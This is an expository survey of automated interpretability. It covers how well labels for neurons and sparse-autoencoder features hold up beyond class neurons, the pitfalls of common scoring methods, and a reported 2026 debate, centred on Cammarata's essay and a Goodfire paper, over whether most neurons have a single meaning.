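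## Where success on simple detectors stops carrying over

A classifier's output neuron for "beagle" is unusually easy to label. Its concept already has a word, because training used that word as a label. The neuron's activation is also the network's score for "beagle", so knowing what makes it fire nearly tells you how it affects the answer. Nobody doubts that the network learned the concept. A hidden neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature may lack any of these advantages.

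### Units with no class name to match

Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons in four 12-layer vision transformers, then sorted the labels into categories to measure how they change with depth. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed much the same progression.

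The number of different labels also rose, from fewer than 100 in an early layer to about twice as many in a late one. In the first layer of one network, 19 neurons got the label "green", while most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. A test on ImageNet's class neurons never requires a label like "green", and it can't show whether those 19 neurons do the same job. They might respond to different shades or patterns of green that common words don't distinguish.

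The study by Dorszewski and colleagues can't show whether neurons become easier to label with depth. They used each layer's own average as the cut-off for keeping a label, so roughly the same number of neurons passed in every layer. They chose this cut-off to make the categories comparable, and they acknowledge that it hides any real difference in how many neurons have a clear label.

Further training on photographs of birds or of blood cells reduced the number of different labels in the late layers of three of the transformers. After the blood-cell training, more of the labels were colours and textures. A neuron's label can therefore go out of date when someone retrains the network.

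*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored labels for randomly chosen neurons at four depths of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Its clarity score measures how reliably text written to fit the label activates the neuron more strongly than ordinary text does. Responsiveness makes the same comparison between real passages that do and don't contain the labeled concept. Purity measures whether the neuron's strong activations are limited to that concept. All three scores are at most 1.

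| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The middle layer was the hardest to label. Puri and colleagues read the examples for 50 random neurons there and found many that responded to several unrelated things. Layer 20 had the best results, but they had tuned their labelling method on that layer, which probably inflated its lead.

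A sparse autoencoder doesn't remove the difficulty. In the same study, autoencoder features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity, because many labels were close to the right concept but imprecise. For example, one feature labeled "belt" fired on the expression "under someone's belt", so text about belts would seldom activate it. Clarity also fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the autoencoder grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000, probably because narrower features need more exact labels.

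Single neurons may not be the right things to label. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In a user study, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that random mixtures of AlexNet's channels match far fewer concepts than the channels themselves, because principal components are not random mixtures. The question doesn't arise for class neurons, because training ties each class to one neuron.

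### High scores that fail on new sentences

Labels for class neurons have been checked against known answers, but labels for hidden units usually have only a score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested how much a high score guarantees. From the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL in 2023, they kept only the most confident, about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and drew 300 of these at random.

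The team made two sets of new sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the team searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label. The team then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

The neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that fitted their GPT-4 labels, and only 50% of the strings that made them fire fitted the label. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) The average F1 score was 0.56. Labels taken at random from other neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. However, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to colour words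 fired on "violet" but not "magenta".

Among the 300 labels, the original simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. Some weakening of the correlation is expected when every score lies between 0.8 and 1, but there was no sign that a label scoring 0.95 was more reliable than one scoring 0.8. The simulation score uses so few random excerpts that they seldom include the inputs on which an overly broad label would fail.

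Free-text labels also lack the reference examples that define class names. ImageNet's photographs show what counts as a beagle, but no such set shows whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Over 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope just as unclear.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses the labelled neurons for the concepts in their labels. For example, they recorded a neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", then inserted it while the network ran on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the network should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They built similar tasks for four groups of labels (numbers, verbs, times and places) that together made up 27% of all labels. In each layer they changed a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose labels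 scored highest.

On every task except numbers, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept's tokens worked far better, and in the first layer the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the network did use some of its neurons for these concepts, but the labels were poor at finding them. No single neuron changed the answer on any task, so a label could be a fair description of what activates a neuron and still be useless for editing the network.

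GPT-2 XL is now an old model and explainers have improved greatly since these results, but the underlying problem persisted. Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the labels that Choi and colleagues published in 2024, and compared the full set with the 10% that had the highest simulation scores. The top 10% was only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and was worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suspect this is because Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer to write labels with high simulation scores.

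### Units better described by what they do

Raising the beagle neuron's activation makes the classifier more likely to answer "beagle". A hidden unit's effect on the output may not match the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature that fires on business competition and makes talk of war more likely, compared ordinary labels with labels based on a feature's effect on the output.

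Two methods measure a feature's effect on the network's output using little compute. VocabProj applies the network's own final step to the feature's direction to score every token in the vocabulary, then selects the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange fixes the feature at a high value while the network reads 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the tokens into a label.

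Researchers tested each label by amplifying its feature while the network continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then doing the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge was right for 49.2% of the labels written from the strongest inputs, 56.5% of the VocabProj labels and 54.9% of the TokenChange labels.

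The order reversed when the test was about inputs. A model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and a label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the labels from strong inputs passed, against 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The test is lenient, because a label that is much too narrow or somewhat too broad can pass.

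Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 random autoencoder features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13% there was no clear relation. So even when both labels were good, using only one would often have left something out.

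Some features seem to have no inputs to describe. One study took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia, a public feature database, listed as dead because they never fired on its text. Prompts written from each feature's output-side tokens activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are far from ordinary text, so they show that a feature can fire but are weaker evidence of what it does in normal use. Still, a labeller who looked only at activating inputs would have had no examples from which to label these features.

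Puri and colleagues also measured how well a label describes a unit's effect on the output. They turned each unit up and down and recorded how much the share of continuations containing the labelled concept could rise, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise. Neurons averaged about 0.01 to 0.03, and autoencoder features about 0.17. The labels may be wrong about the effect, or a single neuron may be too weak to steer the text. The measure also misses units that suppress a concept.

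### Good scores without a trained network

An accurate classifier has clearly learned something, but hidden features with good labels may not reflect any learning, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry). As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, which destroys the information in the text.

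Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit the label. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored worse in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer model, so the scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

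A network with random weights can still have features that are easy to label. It receives the same embedding whenever a given word appears, and much of the difference between words remains after the random computation, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word. For example, one feature from an untrained network fires on "papers", and one from a randomised network fires on "small". "The word 'papers'" is a correct label and its high score is justified, but neither is evidence of anything the network learned.

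Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would show the difference, and tried the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples that falls on one kind of token. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained network but tended to stay low in the random ones, so their features remained tied to single words. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and a label that scored well.

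They conclude that a high average score doesn't establish that a network has learned interesting features, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with a randomised network. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they leave open what causes the overlap.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They also scored similarly at predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Without this comparison, an interpretability score of 0.87 would look like success.

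*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched autoencoder features to the annotations in two photograph collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. The matching scores fell sharply when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced the trained autoencoders, and another annotation-based score fell almost to zero. Such scores can therefore distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, at least for concepts that someone has already annotated.

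Scores can also be high for a reason unrelated to the network or the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The database cuts each activating example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which is therefore at the middle token in 91.3% of the examples. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

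Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule scores 0.880 under a more cautious assumption about the marks. The models also showed little sign of using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it on the few items where it gave the wrong answer. But a model could pass the test without the label, so passing is weak evidence for the label.

OpenAI's 2023 scoring data allowed a different shortcut, because the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly came first in the file. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on the first five excerpts had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

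Chen's last result is more encouraging. On ordinary text cut at random places, which removes the position cue, one commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given labels shuffled between features. An open model reached 0.194 and 0.019. The drop after shuffling shows that the labels do predict something.

### Features nobody chose for being easy

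Many of the best-known successes involve units that researchers selected. Bricken and colleagues picked their Arabic feature partly because it was easy to check, and *Curve Detectors* studied ten neurons that already looked like curve detectors. Success on units like these is weak evidence about how well labeling would work on randomly chosen units.

A small informal experiment from 2026 drew 40 random features of an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 3 27B, from among those with at least 15 recorded activating examples. One set of labels came from each feature's five strongest examples in the usual way. For the other set, a separate model described in words the network's activations on those same examples, and a language model wrote a label from the descriptions. On detection and fuzzing, both sets scored close to chance. On a third test, about 40% of the labels were closer in meaning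 to passages that didn't activate the feature than to passages that did.

This near-chance result comes from 40 features and one judge, so it can't be taken as a general failure rate. It is also far from the median detection score of about 0.74 in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The test was difficult because the labels came from each feature's five strongest examples and were tested on the next ten. For one feature, the top three examples were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. "Redbubble" may be a reasonable label for the strongest examples and wrong for all the weaker ones. The experimenter also didn't rule out an error in the scoring set-up, which could produce results near chance.

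The experimenter went on to suggest sorting features into four types before labelling them:

- **Input features** can be labelled from the token on which they peak and the text just before it. One example is a feature for "Dallas".
- **Output features** can be labelled from what comes next, such as a feature that is active just before the name of a capital city.
- **Cross features** make sense only when the reader looks at the text on both sides of the peak.
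- **Obscure features** have no visible theme on either side.

The proposed procedure would measure how similar the text before the activation peak is across a feature's strongest examples, then do the same for the text after it. A method that uses little compute would handle features with a clear pattern on one side, a stronger model would handle the cross features, and people would examine the obscure ones. Nobody has tested this procedure, but the four types suggest why results on class neurons are a poor guide to other features. A class neuron is both an input feature and an output feature, and the same label fits both roles.

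### What does carry over

The choice of scoring formula carries over fairly well to hidden neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran their checks for overly broad or narrow labels on both hidden and output neurons, and the five formulas that passed were also the top five on units with known concepts. Rank correlation scored only 0.09 on those units, against 0.88 for ordinary correlation, and also failed the checks. For most units, it mainly compares the order of inputs that barely activate the unit.

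Someone choosing a formula can therefore learn a good deal from class neurons. But the checks on hidden neurons have to start from a label that already fits well, so a formula that passes may still give the wrong answer for a neuron that no label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

Most of the protocol also carries over to hidden units, including hiding the answer, fixing the scoring rules in advance, counting near misses separately and calculating what a trivial method would score. But predictions on new inputs have to replace the answer key, labels shuffled between units replace random guessing, and inputs that activate similar units replace the sibling classes.

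CLIP-Dissect labeled the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier with 95% accuracy when its list of candidate labels was the class names, but that figure doesn't carry over to other neurons or other lists.

### A test of transfer

A researcher who wants to know whether a labelling method works beyond class neurons can measure it directly, with the same method on both kinds of unit:

1. **Fix the method first.** Choose the prompts, the number of examples and the cut-offs on units that won't count towards the result. Tuning on one layer and then reporting that layer gives it an unfair advantage, as probably happened with layer 20 in the Puri study.
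2. **Run it on known-label units.** Mark the answers as exact, too broad, too narrow, sibling, unrelated or missing.
3. **Draw hidden units at random, in groups.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 40 features from every layer of each autoencoder. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used 512 features, with 128 from each quarter of the range of firing rates. Combining the two ideas, 50 units from each quarter at each of four depths makes 800. The standard error on a pass rate is then at most about 7 percentage points for one group and 2 for the whole sample.
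4. **Separate the text used for labelling from the text used for testing.** *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with two sets of articles. A model writes each label from up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The test uses up to 50 activating examples from the whole range, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder ones on which a similar feature fires. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.
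5. **Add baselines.** Score shuffled labels and the best rule that ignores the label, on exactly the same items. Where possible, repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights.
6. **Test the output side separately.** Amplify the unit and check whether a judge can match the label to the resulting text. Report this score next to the input score instead of averaging them.
7. **Draw new examples and score again.** van der Ben and colleagues found that the features with the highest scores on one large collection of web text overlapped with those on a similar collection less than random picks would. Labels that look good on only one draw shouldn't count as successes.
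8. **Report every unit that was drawn.** Include the ones that never fired, the ones for which the method gave no label and the ones whose score changed between draws.

Excluding units that rarely fire can change a method's average score more than improving the method would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method's average detection score is 0.90 on 100 units that fire often and 0.55 on 100 that rarely fire, or about 0.73 overall. If the researcher requires at least 200 activating examples per unit, and this removes 75 of the rare units while the other 25 still average 0.55, the overall average rises to 0.83 even though the method hasn't changed.

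## The 2026 relabelling of neurons thought to have no single meaning

When every label proposed for a neuron scores badly, the neuron may have no short label, or nobody may have found it yet. Most interpretability researchers favoured the first explanation, and many of them trained sparse autoencoders to get better units. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view and now rejects it. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, he proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main job, and that poor tools, hasty reading and badly designed networks hid this.

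### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known hard case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve detectors. The 2020 paper *Zoom In*, by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others, presented it as mixing unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description as "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

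For the new essay, Cammarata reopened the grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what one thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

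The new label also fits images that are neither cats nor cars. Head Topics reports that the neuron fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK also lists V-shaped flames and fox faces among the images that make it fire. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Most labelling methods would have had difficulty reaching this answer because their concept lists consist largely of nouns. In the WordNet hierarchy, the nearest common parent of "cat" and "car" is at about the level of "whole", which is too general to be a useful label. Objects in different branches of the hierarchy can still share a shape or pose. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata avoids the problem by asking how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. He reports that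 InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons, each detecting one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

Cammarata also withdraws his earlier interpretation of a second famous example. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an odd combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published example.

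Labellers' mistakes don't explain every neuron that seemed to have no single meaning. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and Cammarata attributes much of this to the network's design. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If he is right, some units in older networks really were hard to label because the network had learned badly.

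### Recursive generalization

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron picks up extra meanings. During training, the neuron starts to detect things related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

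Superposition would produce a different pattern. It groups unrelated things, and many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so there would usually be no middle link between the things in a group.

The chain makes the neuron awkward to label. In an invented example, the neuron fires 100 times, 25 of them on "diy", 60 on other words containing "iy" and 15 on "do it yourself". The label "contains the letters iy" has a precision of 85%, and "do-it-yourself projects" has 40%. Only a label that names both reaches 100%, and that label reads like one for a polysemantic unit. Recursive generalization explains why the two belong together, but a labeller still has to list both.

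Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have a single meaning on closer inspection. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on base64-encoded URLs and some Bengali text. According to the passage in thezvi, the URLs decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the text before each firing. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

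A subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, introduced the idea of recursive generalization. At the time, he had not watched neurons grow during training. He says that this is now easier and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1's original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too grew to respond to related inputs. Anyone with saved copies of a network from different stages of training can test his claim about origins by checking whether "diy" came before "do it yourself".

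### The audits

Cammarata gives rough percentages from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a large open model from Alibaba. Hindustan Times reports another audit, of GPT-2 XL, whose neurons Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI had tried to label in 2023.

| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
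| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, from a random 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, as thezvi also points out. They come from different models, and the 2026 audit of GPT-2 XL suggests that the change of model accounts for some of the gap. The standards differ even more. In 2023, the team judged its labels by how well they predicted a neuron's activations. The 2026 audits tested whether a pole or neuron has one main job, which it can have even if no label predicts its activations well. A fair comparison would use the 2023 method to score the new labels on the same GPT-2 XL neurons.

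The 70% figure has a standard error of only about 2 percentage points for 500 neurons, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change it a lot.

The audit results also depend on the auditor's choices, such as how far to look into a neuron's weak activations and whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for Donald Trump include responses to MAGA hats and people connected with him. On small samples that he studied more closely, looking at strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He says he would rather not give a single score, but early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without one.

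The categories in the Qwen audit add up to about 100%, and none of them covers a pole with two unrelated jobs that the auditors understood. Either the audits found almost no such poles, or the auditors classified them as "related" or "not yet understood". An auditor who expects everything in a neuron to be related would tend to classify them that way.

Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share too, but there is a good reason to do it. In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

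a = σ(g) · u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. The function σ stays close to zero when g is well below zero, and close to g when g is large. With g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is about 5.3. With g = 2 and u = −3, it is about −5.3. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strong positive activation needs an input that lines up with the sum of the two lists of weights, while a strong negative one depends on their difference. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can respond to unrelated things. Calling a neuron polysemantic because it has one label for each sign would be misleading, since its design allows for this.

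### Descriptions that agents write and test

The essay's percentages are based on judgment. In November 2026, five researchers at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published a companion paper with measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons belong to separate groups called experts and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

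The paper tests three possible reasons why neurons could be hopeless as units of analysis. Single neurons might seldom play an identifiable role in the network's computation. Each might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

The researchers began by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons on each token and setting the weaker activations to zero. The model's loss, the error in its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This bears on the old argument about whether weak activations belong to a unit's meaning, because if the network barely uses them, a label that ignores them leaves out little. The 2.9% is an average, though, so weak activations could still matter a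 good deal on a few kinds of text.

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues examined the circuits around it, tracing which earlier neurons drove a given firing and how later neurons used the result. They grouped the neuron's firings by these traces and called each group a mode. Two firings on very different texts fall into the same mode if the network is doing the same thing both times, while firings on similar texts can fall into different modes.

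Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the rest had a few modes. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a labeller who read only its typical strong examples would probably miss. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

Grouping by circuit is a better standard than asking a reader whether two topics seem related, because the answer wouldn't depend on the reader's imagination. The cat-and-car neuron would have one function if the same edge and angle detectors drive it on both cats and cars. It would have two if detectors for cat parts drive it on cats and detectors for car parts drive it on cars, even if the pictures all look V-shaped.

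Research agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it fires strongly. Deleting a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values in its place recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
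- **Synthesis.** Using the description, a model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is impressive, but comparing against random text makes the test easy. If a neuron seldom fires, even a judge with 95% accuracy will mostly flag passages that don't activate it. Near misses, such as passages about Wyoming for the Colorado neuron, would be a harder test.

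Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests, because it measures whether the description is good enough to replace the neuron inside the network. It resembles the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues tried in 2023. The 73% is a share of the loss increase that can be recovered, not of the full increase caused by deleting the neuron. For example, if deleting a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and at most 8 can be recovered, a score of 73% means the description recovers about 5.8 units, or 58% of the full increase.

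Synthesis is good evidence that the agents found something that drives the neuron, because they had to produce the effect, not just recognise it. Like other tests on generated inputs, it doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow, such as "Denver" for the Colorado neuron.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a label

Some of the evidence involves no labels, which helps because people who believe that neurons have single meanings may judge labels generously. Shabalin and Piotrowski, one of them in Anthropic's Fellows programme, studied transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through a large set of features. Researchers use them for the same reason they use sparse autoencoders.

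Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a good share of the features in 13 public transcoders were copies of single neurons, even though transcoders can learn features in any direction. They counted a feature as a copy if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers, copies made up over half of all feature activations. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 57.9% in the smallest to 82.8% in the largest. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the copies reappeared but most of the other features did not.

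It did so only from about the middle of the network on. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, the copies accounted for almost none of the activity, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. A copy fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so even where a feature and a neuron match, the feature covers only part of what the neuron responds to.

The same study measured how easy it is to tell the units apart by their examples. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations. When the examples came from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' did. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activations but can be monosemantic at the strongest ones. They also find that the weaker activations form several coherent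 clusters.

*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a similar pattern but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. Its agents break a neuron's activations into small components of meaning, group these into modes, and revise the description of each mode against the neuron's real activations. The paper presents this as a way to uncover hidden polysemanticity, while Tigges and colleagues also find modes but present them as a reason for optimism. The disagreement is partly over what to call a neuron with one large cluster of firings and a few small ones.

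Even when neurons have clear meanings, a given concept may not have its own neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. They picked the best neuron and the best transcoder feature for each phrase and read the text that activated each one most strongly. For 75.6% of the phrases, the feature's strongest example contained the phrase. For neurons the share was close to zero, even though a classifier built on the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. The share for neurons was 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them. An auditor who wants to find one narrow concept may still need learned features, even if every neuron has an excellent label.

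Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are together enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. They found these circuits by searching for neurons that matter to the output, which didn't require labelling the neurons first.

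### The objections

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Other interpretability researchers were also unenthusiastic, while some staff at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment.

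Cammarata's essay anticipates this objection. He grants that the percentages shift with the threshold for "one thing", but argues that this matters little because the important question is why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable answer for someone studying how networks learn, but it is less helpful for someone who needs the label. A label that omits the "do it yourself" offshoot will mispredict the neuron's behaviour whether or not the offshoot makes sense. The companion paper gives a better reply, since its modes come from circuits and its descriptions have to pass tests.

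Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his joke that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. His serious point is that every label could be correct and still not reveal the plan, because no label describes the combination. Head Topics reports a related objection, that understanding a network also means explaining how its neurons connect into circuits.

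Cammarata expects the labels to help with this. In passages quoted by thezvi, he argues that each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword, and that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out a fuzzy concept like "deception" from a pool of unexplained neurons. He calls the most ambitious version of this highly speculative. The crossword argument seems right, and Arora's circuits are an encouraging start, but they cover only verb agreement and state capitals. Nobody has yet used labelled neurons to find a plan researchers didn't already know to look for.

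testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which prompts and documents Goodfire used, since labels are useful for safety when they predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles with a new rule that the model has to learn from the prompt. This objection is worth taking seriously because the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changed with the text collection. A neuron with one mode on web text may have another that appears only in jailbreaks.

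The most detailed challenge so far is a measurement. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and asked how many neurons a model has to keep on each token. The study covered 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* they needed went up in every family of ordinary models:

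| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, because inneratom-ai measured how many neurons matter and didn't label any. But it suggests a limit on how much labels would help a reader. If 90% of the 286,000 neurons that matter on one token had a single job, 28,600 would not. Either number is too many neurons for a person to read through, and even an agent would need a way to choose which ones to look at. But keeping a model's predictions intact on every kind of text is far more demanding than explaining one behaviour, for which Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons.

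The same study questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. The 7.8% figure leaves out a shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. Once inneratom-ai counted it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needed 12%.

The study also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons fired strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting, and a label such as "fires on legal terms" might describe which tokens the router sends to the neuron. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on the model that Goodfire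 tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the problem may not arise there. It has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would be a more direct test.

### Whether a unifying label was found or fitted

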